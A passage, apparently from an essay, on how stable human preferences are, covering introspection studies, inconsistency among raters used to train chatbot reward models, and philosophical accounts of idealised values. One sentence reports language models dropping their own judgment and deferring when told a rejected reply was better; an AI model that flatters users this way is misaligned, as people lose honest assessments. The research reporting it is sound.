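and she tends to choose the home with the higher total. Morris and colleagues worked out which weights best fitted each person's choices, and compared them with the weights the person reported afterwards. They also allowed for shortcuts such as deciding on one feature alone. Earlier researchers had assumed that everybody used the full sum, which only about 40% of the people in these experiments did.

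The average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 in one experiment and 0.86 in another. About half of these people had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. When people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer for one of their choices, the average was lower, at 0.57. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, on how parents choose schools, gives a typical range of 0.40 to 0.70 for weights measured in different ways. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and their average guess was 0.44. People were worse at saying how they had combined the features. Between 35% and 47% identified the right combination of shortcuts, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

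These experiments also directly tested Nisbett and Wilson's explanation that people understand their own choices only as an outsider would. If that is right, an outsider who sees the same choices should understand them equally well. Morris and colleagues showed other people every choice that one person had made, and paid them to estimate that person's weights accurately. Their average correlations were lower than the choosers' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Introspection would explain the gap, but so would ordinary self-knowledge, such as remembering that one has always hated small flats, and Morris and colleagues could not rule this out completely. The source of Ruth's knowledge hardly matters to the council as long as her report is accurate.

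The conditions were unusually favourable, though. A table listed everything people were supposed to consider, and the instructions told them to pay attention to how they were choosing. The table also left out the kind of influence Nisbett and Wilson studied. People could have tended to pick whichever home was on the right without noticing, and still reported accurately that they cared more about size than traffic. So I see no real conflict between the two sets of results. People seem to know fairly well how much they care about the things they are weighing up, but to know much less about influences they would not think of as reasons.

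### When looking for reasons changes the choice

Timothy Wilson, who ran the stockings experiment with Nisbett, later asked whether looking for reasons could make people choose worse. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Students who just tasted the jams gave ratings that agreed fairly well with the experts' ranking, with an average correlation of 0.55. The correlation was only 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam.

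Students may have no reason to like the same jam as experts. In *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson and colleagues used a better standard, the students' own later opinions. Students chose a poster to take home, either a reproduction of a painting or something humorous. Those who had analysed their reasons were more likely to take a humorous poster, and a few weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice than students who had not analysed theirs. Wilson explained this by suggesting that when people analyse their reasons, they base their choice on the ones that come to mind readily and are easy to put into words. It is easier to explain the appeal of a humorous poster than that of a Monet, even for someone who would rather have the Monet on her wall.

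Both experiments were small. Later researchers have found the effect again, but not for every kind of judgment. *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?* (McMackin and Slovic, 2000) found that giving reasons made people worse at an intuitive task, judging advertisements, but better at estimating facts such as the length of the Amazon. A large replication, *On Making the Right Choice* (Nieuwenstein et al., 2015), found no evidence for the bolder claim that people make better complex decisions when distracted from thinking. The replication did not test Wilson's idea, but it should make us wary of advising people not to think.

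I would take Wilson's results as a warning about matters of taste, where there may be little to analyse and the reasons that come to mind can be irrelevant. They are weaker evidence about whether Ruth should think hard about a traffic policy, because there she has facts to learn and other people to consider.

### Predicting how it will feel

The students with the humorous posters had in effect made a bad forecast. Psychologists call predictions of one's own feelings *affective forecasting*, and have found that people often expect events to affect them more strongly, and for longer, than they do. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors to predict how happy they would be in the years after being granted or refused tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected to be much happier for several years if they got tenure than if they didn't. But former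 assistant professors who had been refused tenure within the previous five years were about as happy as those who had received it.

That comparison involved different people, who might have differed in other ways. Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert avoided the problem in *Location, Location, Location* (2003) by following the same students before and after their university assigned them to houses at random. The students expected to be much happier in the desirable houses, but a year later happiness differed little between the houses. They seem to have thought mostly about how the houses differed, and too little about things that would be the same in any house, such as the friends they would live with.

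Levine, Lench and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that much of this error came from the questions researchers asked. Someone who predicts how she will feel if her candidate loses is probably imagining how she will feel about the election. If researchers later ask how happy she is in general, she will also consider other things, such as her job, and her prediction will look exaggerated. When Levine and colleagues instead asked people afterwards how they felt about the event itself, the overestimate largely disappeared. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well* (2013) that many experiments that found the bias did not have this flaw.

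The criticism does seem to explain part of the effect, and it shows that such predictions are useful for learning how people will feel when they think about a change. Ruth may know exactly how annoyed she will be whenever she thinks about a longer journey, but she probably won't allow for how seldom she will think about it after the first month. If the council wants to know how the change would affect her life as a whole, it should expect her to overestimate the effect.

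### When should the council believe Ruth?

Suppose the council shows Ruth a series of possible journeys that differ in cost, time and pollution, and then asks how much each of these mattered to her. It should take her answer seriously but also compare it with her choices, because some people in the experiments by Morris and colleagues did worse than chance. It should not rely much on how sure she sounds, because people's ratings of their own capacity for insight did not predict their accuracy in those experiments.

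Her explanation for a single tick on a form deserves much less weight. If she says the order of the options had no effect on her, the council should ignore that claim and test for an effect by giving different residents the options in different orders. If it wants to know how she reached her answer, it should ask what she considered before asking her to defend anything.

The council can be more confident that Ruth cares about clean air if she has said so in several settings and objects when someone misstates her answer to her.

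Her forecast is probably right about whether she would like the new journey, but less reliable about how much difference it would make to her. Other people's experience may help. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert and colleagues found that women predicted their enjoyment of a speed date better from another woman's rating of the same man than from his photograph and profile. The council could ask people who already cycle Ruth's route what they think of it, or lend her a bicycle for a month and ask her again.

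## How stable are the human judgments used to train AI systems?

Chatbot developers rarely go back to their raters the way the council can go back to Ruth. As Wu points out, they assume that one person's rating of a pair of replies is as good as another's, so one rating per pair is enough. With only one rating, they can't tell whether the rater would have chosen the other reply the next day or under different instructions.

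### What a reward model learns from conflicting answers

Developers usually build reward models on the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Each reply gets a score, or reward, *r*. The probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

The predicted split between raters depends only on the gap between the two scores. With no gap, raters should split evenly. With a gap of 1 in A's favor, about 73% should prefer A, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If a share *p* of raters chose A, the best-fitting gap is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

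Suppose a developer shows raters two replies to the question about getting to work, one recommending a cycle route and the other a car park. Half the raters read "Which reply would you show the user?", and 90% of them choose the cycle route. The other half read "Which reply would you hide from the user?", and so many hide the cycle route that only 30% keep it. With two replies on the screen, both questions ask for the same decision. The gaps in favour of the cycle route are:

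- "Show" wording: ln(0.90 / 0.10) ≈ 2.20
- "Hide" wording: ln(0.30 / 0.70) ≈ −0.85
- Both groups pooled equally: ln(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 0.41

Raters strongly favoured the cycle route under one wording and favoured the car park under the other, but the pooled figure shows a weak preference for the cycle route. Hiring more raters would only measure the 60% more precisely. The result also depends on the share of raters who saw each wording. The gap would be 1.10 if three-quarters had read the "show" version. If only a quarter had, it would be −0.20, and the chatbot would learn to recommend the car park.

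### How often do people contradict themselves?

Those percentages are invented. To measure how often real people change their answers, researchers have to ask them the same question more than once. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) did this by asking people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of its two studies, people judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise.

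Three of the six pairs were easy. The 52 people whose answers the team analysed picked their usual patient in those pairs at least 99% of the time. The other three pairs were harder and divided people. In one, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. People picked their usual patient in the harder pairs 86% to 88% of the time.

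Someone who picks her usual patient 86% of the time will still give conflicting answers on any two occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14), assuming her answers are independent. When pairs were repeated, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer at least once.

Much of the instability seems to come from close calls. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature of a patient. On the harder pairs, people were less stable when the model gave the two patients similar scores. The model allows for this, because a small gap in scores means the probability of choosing either patient is near 50%. So a reward model that scores the two patients almost equally may accurately reflect a person who can't decide between them. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the result would still matter to the patients.

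Choosing between kidney patients is a long way from rating chatbots. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases where the same person had scored an identical reply from the same chatbot to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. They read each case and sorted it into one of four types:

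| Type | What the rating reflects | Example from PRISM | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference | The reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
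| Measurement artifact | A failure of the rating process, such as a misreading | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not fully settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the cases show that such contradictions occur in real ratings, but not how common they are. They also looked at 683 pairs of near-identical prompts, each pair rated by one person, and found that the scores were at least 15 points apart in 136 of them, or 20%. But only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical replies. In the others, the rater may have liked one reply better.

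The labels are also interpretations. The team labeled every inconsistent rating of small talk a non-attitude because they thought nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. But some of these ratings might reflect constructed preferences. For example, a rater might give "Hi there!" full marks one day because nothing is wrong with it, and only 10 another day because it contains no information.

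Ghafouri and colleagues studied the effect of wording using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts asked for essentially the same thing in different words. People's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. This difference could reflect ignorance rather than an unstable value, since few people know what boron does in a reactor and maximising output sounds like good engineering.

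Ghafouri and colleagues then tested the effect of removing inconsistent raters. Nobody in PluriHarms had rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers measured consistency by comparing how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied within random sets of prompts that person had rated. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. With small groups of raters, removing the less consistent half changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful in 18.6% of cases.

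This measure has a serious weakness, because prompts on the same theme can differ a great deal. A careful rater who gives a low score to a question about avoiding self-injury and a high score to a request for methods will look inconsistent, while someone who gives 100 to anything that mentions self-injury will look consistent. The filter could therefore remove the more discerning raters, which might also explain why the remaining ones saw more harm.

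The 18.6% is also hard to trace. The paper's appendix reports 17 prompts that flipped when only the steadier half of raters judged them and 11 that flipped when only the less steady half did, but it doesn't explain how these counts relate to the percentage. The choice of raters clearly affects the verdicts, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether their filter would produce a better reward model.

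### Changed minds or noise?

If Ruth rates the same reply differently in May and June, a developer needs to know why. The June rating should replace the May one if she has changed her mind, but not if she was tired in June. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to tell these explanations apart with a bigger version of the kidney study. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions. These 404 departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair.

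The team measured two kinds of stability. *Response stability* is how often a person gives her usual answer to a repeated pair. *Model stability* is about whether her priorities seem to stay the same. To measure it, they fitted a separate statistical model to each session's answers and had the models predict her choices for thousands of new pairs. If *o* is the share of predictions on which two sessions' models agree, and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

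model stability = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance would give 50%, the score is 0.6.

Keswani and colleagues split people at the median on each measure. On both measures, 147 people were stable, while 49 gave stable answers although their fitted models shifted. Both groups tended to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. Another 55 people answered the repeated pairs inconsistently while their models changed little, which looks like noise around settled priorities. The remaining 153 were unstable on both measures, and the weights that best fitted their choices changed a lot from session to session.

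It is hard to tell whether the 153 participants were changing their minds or answering haphazardly, since models fitted to haphazard answers would also differ between sessions. Models would not agree completely even if people were perfectly consistent. When Boerstler and colleagues simulated people who always followed one fixed rule, models from different sessions agreed on about 89% of pairs, compared with about 80% for real people.

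The time between sessions can help distinguish gradual changes of mind from noise, as it did in Converse's surveys of American voters. Sessions further apart agreed less, as gradual change would produce, but only slightly, with a correlation of −0.12 across all participants. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to have existed even between neighbouring sessions. However, when Keswani and colleagues trained models on one session from the least stable group, the models' errors grew for later answers in three of four comparisons. A constant level of noise would not cause that, although growing fatigue might. The group probably includes both people whose priorities changed and people who answered erratically.

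Even a clear trend can have more than one explanation. People who considered fewer features over time may have worked out what mattered to them or grown tired of reading about patients. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices to tell these explanations apart. Stated reasons have their own problems, but the kidney task has much the same format as the experiments on choosing a home, where people reported their priorities fairly accurately.

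### Would anyone notice the bad ratings?

Wu tested whether raters would notice if their choices were mislabeled. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies from a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. After four of those choices, Wu showed them the rejected reply on the next page, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain why it was better. They did not object in 91% of the 200 swaps. The experiments with swapped faces had found a similar rate of immediate detection.

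However, participants had not always forgotten their original choice. In 69 of the 200 cases, their reasons fitted the reply they had originally picked, and in only 42 did they fit the swapped one. Most of the other explanations were too vague to classify. About 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including several who had never objected but described them in a questionnaire afterwards. Crowdworkers may see little point in objecting when they have more pairs to get through.

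The sample was small, and Wu used language models to classify most of the explanations. The 91% suggests that developers would catch few wrong labels by asking raters to review their own. It does not mean that 91% of labels are wrong, because nobody swaps raters' choices in normal work. As more direct evidence of a problem, Wu reports that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs, when chance agreement would be 50%.

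Wu then measured how wrong labels affect a reward model by swapping the labels on up to half of 160,800 training pairs. Swapping 16% at random halved a small model's average score gap between preferred and rejected replies, while halving the gap took 33% in a model about 23 times larger. But developers usually check *accuracy*, the share of test pairs where the model gives the higher score to the reply that raters preferred. The small model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped.

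The Bradley-Terry model helps explain why accuracy hides the damage. If a share *s* of labels flips at random, the share of raters who appear to prefer A becomes

*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*s*.

Suppose 90% of raters prefer A and 20% of the labels flip. The data will then show 74% preferring A, and the best-fitting score gap will fall from 2.20 to 1.05. But A will still have the higher score, so the model will rank this pair correctly.

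Swapping 10% of the labels also reversed which reply the small model ranked higher on about 11% of test pairs. For a developer who only wants the better reply, these reversals matter more than the smaller gap. Accuracy barely moved because most of the reversals cancelled out, with about 6% of pairs that must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of these reversals might also have happened between two models trained on clean labels.

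Wu found that swapping the labels on the closest 30% of pairs did much more damage than swapping them on the clearest 30%. This is worrying because people also waver most on close pairs. But Wu reversed all the labels on those pairs, whereas raters who can't decide will reverse only some.

Finally, Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 replies, and used the model trained on unswapped labels to judge the picks. When half the labels were swapped, the model's picks were no better than random. That model's own scores still rose as it had more replies to choose from, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of four, whatever the scores measure. A developer who watched only those scores would think the model was working well.

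### Can developers correct for unstable ratings?

Some contradictions come from inattention. A rater who gives 47 to a reply that only repeats the user's words has probably not read it. Several of the PRISM examples also include a score of exactly 50, which could mean that the rater left the scale in the middle. But carelessness explains little of the inconsistency in the kidney studies. Boerstler and colleagues discarded sessions in which people failed attention checks, and asked people to confirm every choice in the larger study. On one hard pair, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. Better screening would remove some bad ratings, but people would still be inconsistent when the choice is close.

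Averaging works when people's errors point in different directions. In PluriHarms, about 22% of people rated two versions of a question about reverse-engineering an app to find security weaknesses more than 30 points apart, yet the averages were 48 and 49. With the reactor prompts, about 24% of people gave ratings that far apart, but the averages were 80 and 65. More raters would not remove that difference. A developer who has tried only one wording can't tell whether a different wording would change the average.

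Developers can also reply that the method works. Many people find chatbots trained on human ratings useful, which would be odd if the ratings were mostly noise. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many rating tasks involve clear differences in quality, and people in the kidney studies almost always gave the same answer when an easy pair was repeated. Wu cites evidence that reward models can still work when up to 30% or 40% of labels contain random errors.

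So the good results probably reflect reliable ratings in clear cases. They are weaker evidence about contested questions, especially if developers test a chatbot with raters and questions similar to those used in training, because a bias the raters share would then count as success. Large errors can also go unnoticed. Wu mentions that UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of rated replies, had a bug in its scores that nobody found until months after the dataset's release. Correcting the scores changed the preferred reply in nearly half the examples.

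Replacing people with AI judges may only replace one problem with another. Wu asked 13 language models to choose between replies, then told them that the reply they had rejected was much better and that they should reconsider. The median model switched to it 91% of the time.

The most promising correction is a richer statistical model. If the developer in the earlier example records which wording each rater saw, she can fit a gap of *g* + *w* for "show" and *g* − *w* for "hide". Setting *g* ≈ 0.68 and *w* ≈ 1.52 fits both groups exactly, which means the wording affects the ratings more than the replies do. She would need to vary the wording on purpose. She could also repeat some questions to measure how consistent individual raters are. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add about 5% to the cost of collecting ratings.

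Ghafouri and colleagues object that a noise model treats different kinds of failure as different amounts of the same thing. A non-attitude contains no information about values, while a constructed preference contains some, provided the developer knows what prompted it. The 0.68 in the example has a similar problem, because it is only the midpoint between the results for two wordings that somebody happened to choose, and a third wording would probably move it. The developer can't tell from the raters' clicks whether "hide" merely confused people or made them think of a dangerous junction on the cycle route. In the first case the developer should ignore the answers to that wording, but in the second they may be the better answers.

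## When answers conflict, is there a true value underneath them?

A developer who can't tell what her raters' clicks mean could instead try to infer people's goals from what they do. Computer scientists call this *inverse reinforcement learning*, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a goal and looks for behaviour that achieves it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that no amount of behaviour is enough without an assumption about how people go wrong. Even long records of Ruth's choices in shops, at work and on the road therefore couldn't by themselves show which of her conflicting answers was the mistake.

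### Why behaviour can't settle the matter

Suppose Ruth takes tea every time the office machine offers her tea or coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person in two parts. A *reward function* gives each option a score for how much she wants it. A *planner* turns the scores into actions, and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions, and at least three explanations fit them:

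| Explanation | Score for tea | Score for coffee | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes tea and plans well | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest score |
| She dislikes tea and plans as badly as possible | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest score |
| She has no preference | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the scores |

Watching Ruth for longer would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, and all three explanations still fit. Asking her doesn't help either, because speaking is also behaviour. If she says she likes tea, a perfectly bad planner who hated tea and wanted people to know it would say the same thing. Any set of scores fits any behaviour if the observer can choose the planner freely. An AI that acted on the wrong scores could do great harm. Whatever it did, it would fall short of the best outcome by at least half the largest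 possible shortfall under some set of scores that fits everything Ruth does.

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce an explanation. Running an explanation's planner on its scores reproduces Ruth's behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The explanations in the table are hardly longer than that program. One of them only adds "give a point to whatever Ruth does, then take the highest score". A realistic account would have to state how strong each of her biases is and explain why an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine. So the simplest explanations include silly ones, and the realistic one is probably not among them.

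That last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. They also have to assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right explanation is the shortest. Their second argument does not need the conjecture. If we put a minus sign in front of both the scores and the planner in the most realistic account of Ruth, the new account is almost exactly as short and predicts the same behaviour, but in it she wants the opposite of everything she wants in the original.

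Nobody believes that about Ruth, because we assume that people mostly pursue what they want and fail in familiar ways. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*, and point out that people must share many of them, since they often agree about who is making a mistake. Biology doesn't remove the need for such an assumption. A perfectly bad planner would have starved long ago, but that counts against the explanation only if Ruth wants to eat, and human goals are not the same as the goals one might attribute to evolution.

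A milder version of the problem affects ordinary inferences. Ruth drives to work four days out of five. Researchers often assume that people are *noisily rational*, which means that they choose better options more often but make random slips. By the formula that reward models use, her record then puts the car's score above the bicycle's by ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39. But suppose habit adds an amount *h* to the pull of the car each morning without making the car any better for her. Then

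value of car − value of bicycle = 1.39 − *h*.

She values the car more if *h* is 0.5 and the bicycle more if it is 2. The car park's records determine only the total. An observer could look at what she does in a week when something disrupts her routine, but that would assume that choices made outside a routine are closer to what she wants.

### What people click on and what they want to see

Social media companies make an assumption of this kind when they rank posts by *engagement*, meaning clicks, replies and other reactions. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested it on American users of Twitter in February 2023. They compared the posts selected by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm with those the same users would have seen in a newest-first feed. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged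 posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, according to Pandey and Milli, but were less likely to prefer the political posts it chose. When the team re-ranked the posts by what users said they wanted to see, the feeds became less angry and hostile, though possibly more of an echo chamber.

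More recent research on X, formerly Twitter, found a similar pattern. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports that posts that conflicted with users' stated values were more likely to appear in their feeds than posts that matched them. According to 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds*, users who identified as Democrats replied to confront such posts, and the algorithm then showed those users more of them.

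If Ruth writes a furious reply at midnight, she may enjoy arguing, feel a duty to correct a falsehood, or be unable to stop herself. A company that ranks posts by engagement treats her reply as a sign that she wants more posts like the one she answered, while a company that ranked them by stated wishes would treat it as a lapse. The second assumption seems more plausible, given how people said the posts made them feel. But people may not admit to enjoying a fight, and Milli and colleagues allow that some users might still prefer hostile posts after thinking it over. The experiments show that engagement and stated wishes diverge, but calling either one a mistake requires further judgment.

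### Is there a rational person inside?

Economists who want to respect people's preferences have the same difficulty. Many use *preference purification*, in which they treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without limits on her attention, information, reasoning or self-control. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this assumes each person has a perfectly rational agent inside her, and that her psychology distorts that agent's consistent preferences.

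In an experiment with coffee mugs, some students chose between a mug and various amounts of money, and their median valuation was $3.12. Others received the mug first and said what they would sell it for, and their median was $7.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, so the gap looks irrational. But we can't tell from this whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

Infante and colleagues also imagine removing all of someone's mental limitations. Joe picks whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. The imagined SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes and feelings, but perfect attention, memory, reasoning and self-control. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health. If his reasons don't settle how to weigh enjoyment against health, he has no reason to resist picking whichever is displayed more prominently. His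 choices would then depend on the display just as Joe's do, although he has made no error.

Purification does work in some cases. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing is making a mistake. Price is an outside standard for judging that choice, since almost everyone would rather pay less, but there is no such standard for choosing between cake and fruit.

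Nor does purification need to assume an inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends it by appeal to structural rationality, the requirement that a person's preferences fit together. On this view, purified preferences are the ones she ought to have, whether or not they are already inside her. But a person can often make her preferences consistent in several ways, as Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, illustrates with three flats:

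| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

Someone who counts advantages will prefer D to C because D is bigger and has a shorter commute, E to D because E is bigger and closer to nature, and C to E because C has a shorter commute and is closer to nature. These preferences are circular, so she must reverse at least one of them to be consistent. But if she has never decided how much space is worth a longer commute, nothing in her attitudes determines which one. Thoma grants that she ought to be consistent, but argues that this doesn't mean she already has one true ranking.

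When a person's conflicting answers leave their preference unsettled, an economist who fills the gap may use the economist's own values. Thoma notes that advocates of nudging tend to assume that people really prefer the healthier snack, and that some methods for removing bias from risky choices impose a neutral attitude to risk. These may be good policies, but it is misleading to say they reflect the person's own preferences.

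### What would Ruth want if she knew more?

A long tradition in philosophy takes as its standard what the person herself would want under better conditions. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by having people imagine the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly, without telling them what to value. He called this *cognitive psychotherapy* and counted a desire as rational if it would survive it. If Ruth watched film shot from a driver's seat on a wet night, she would probably lose her desire to ride home without lights.

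In Peter Railton's version, from *Facts and Values* (1986), what is good for a person is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully informed and thinking clearly. The change matters because the informed person and the actual one are in different situations. An informed Ruth would know every street in the city and not need a map, but she would want the actual Ruth to carry one. Both theories supply the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say we need, because both theories count false beliefs and bad reasoning as errors and keep the desires that remain.

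Information alone may not change Ruth's wish to send through traffic down the next street. John Rawls described a method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that might do more. People start from their considered judgments, made calmly and with nothing to gain, and look for principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, they revise whichever seems weaker, until their principles and judgments all fit together. Rawls called the result *reflective equilibrium*. Suppose Ruth was outraged when a haulage firm moved its depot next to her mother's house because rents there were low. The principle behind her outrage also rules out her traffic plan, so she has to give something up. She might drop the plan or decide that the firm did nothing wrong.

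Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). If someone asks for box A because she thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in a sense she wants box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where those wishes agreed. He recognised that the extrapolation might not settle on one answer, and called that uncertainty *spread*.

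### Could anyone be fully informed?

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubted that one person could have all the information these theories require. To compare the lives open to her, Ruth would have to know what each is like to live. But Sobel pointed out that some lives depend on not knowing the others. Nobody who remembers living in a big city can experience the life of an Amish person who has never known anything else. If Ruth tried the lives one after another, the earlier ones would affect how she experienced the later ones. If she forgot each life before starting the next, she would still need a viewpoint from which to compare them afterwards, and it is unclear whose that would be.

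In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati questioned the authority of such a fully informed person. What people make of a fact depends on their character, and absorbing this much experience would change anyone's character. A Ruth who knows what it is like to be a monk and a racing driver may be so different from the actual Ruth that it isn't obvious why the actual Ruth should care what she wants for her.

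Smaller corrections raise a different problem. David Velleman argued in *Brandt's Definition of 'Good'* (1988) that the same facts can affect a person's desires differently depending on how they are presented. A table of casualties might persuade Ruth to buy bicycle lights, while photographs of the casualties might make her give up cycling altogether. Both are vivid and accurate, and Brandt's test provides no way to decide which she should look at.

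These objections barely weaken the claim that Ruth is wrong about her lights, because she needs only one fact to see that, and almost any honest presentation of it would make her safer. The objections are more serious for the idea that she has a complete set of idealised values that an AI could look up.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, asks who chooses the conditions for idealising a person's values. There are many ways to idealise her, such as giving her more facts, a thousand years to think or a crowd of copies to argue with, and they may lead to different values. Her present attitudes might not favour any of these. Even if they did, it is unclear why her opinions about procedures should outrank her opinions about everything else. Carlsmith imagines that a vastly enhanced version of himself favours a world he can't understand, and compares it with a world of happy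 puppies, whose appeal he can see. Deferring to the enhanced version would not obviously be wiser than choosing the puppies.

Someone could avoid ending up with such a stranger by changing in small steps and approving each before taking the next. This seems sensible, but a person could start in either of two directions, approve every step, and end up in a different place depending on which they chose. Steiner's point about reading lists and framing raises the same worry, that better conditions could make Ruth's view more informed without leading her to one particular view.

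### Two orders of reading

Suppose Ruth has a month to decide what she thinks of the charge for driving into the city centre. She has two accurate reports to read, one about children with asthma who live beside the main road and the other about cleaners who have to drive in at night because there are no buses.

If she starts with the asthma report, she concludes that people should pay for the harm they do to others. She also uses the principle to decide what she thinks about wood stoves and noisy deliveries. When she reads about the cleaners, she is troubled and decides that low earners should get a discount, but she supports the charge.

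If she starts with the cleaners, she concludes that nobody should be priced out of getting to work, and she applies that principle to rail fares and hospital parking. The asthma report troubles her just as much. She opposes the charge and decides that the council should buy cleaner buses out of general taxation.

Either way she has read the same reports with the same care, and her view takes both into account. A simple model shows how this can happen. Let *a* be the strength of her conviction that people should pay for harm, and *b* the strength of her conviction that people should be able to afford to get to work. Let *k* be the combined strength of the other judgments she has based on whichever principle she adopted first. When the principles conflict, she overrides the one that costs her less to override, counting the judgments that depend on it. Then

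- starting with asthma, she ends up supporting the charge if *a* + *k* > *b*
- starting with the cleaners, she ends up opposing it if *b* + *k* > *a*

Both conditions hold whenever the difference between *a* and *b* is smaller than *k*. With *a* = 4, *b* = 3 and *k* = 2, she supports the charge by 6 to 3 in one case and opposes it by 5 to 4 in the other. Rereading the reports would not change her mind, because the balance stays the same. If *a* were 7, she would support the charge whichever report came first, since 7 is more than 3 + 2.

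A critic could say that Ruth should ignore *k* and compare 4 with 3, since she formed those other judgments only because of what she read first. That is good advice if she can follow it. But by the end of the month her views on rail fares may be convictions in their own right, and Rawls's method has no rule for discounting a considered judgment because of when it formed. The numbers 4 and 3 are also invented, and real people may not have convictions with such exact strengths, as the experiments on constructed preferences suggest.

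Some evidence suggests that the outcome of real reflection depends on the order of questions and the arguments people hear. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one study in which people assessed their own values differently depending on question order, and another in which some participants changed their minds about which gamble was rational after hearing an argument for one side. These shifts were immediate, so they don't show that such differences would survive months of careful thought. Nobody can rerun Ruth's month, but researchers could give the same reports to large groups in random order and see whether the groups still disagreed a year later.

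### What to do with more than one answer

The council could limit itself to actions that every good procedure supports. Ruth would welcome night buses whichever report she read first, because they would reduce traffic and help the cleaners. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel formalized this approach. They discard choices a person made when she couldn't pay attention or think properly, then treat one option as better for her only if she keeps choosing it when irrelevant circumstances change. According to Thoma, economists have used their method to assess default contributions to pension plans.

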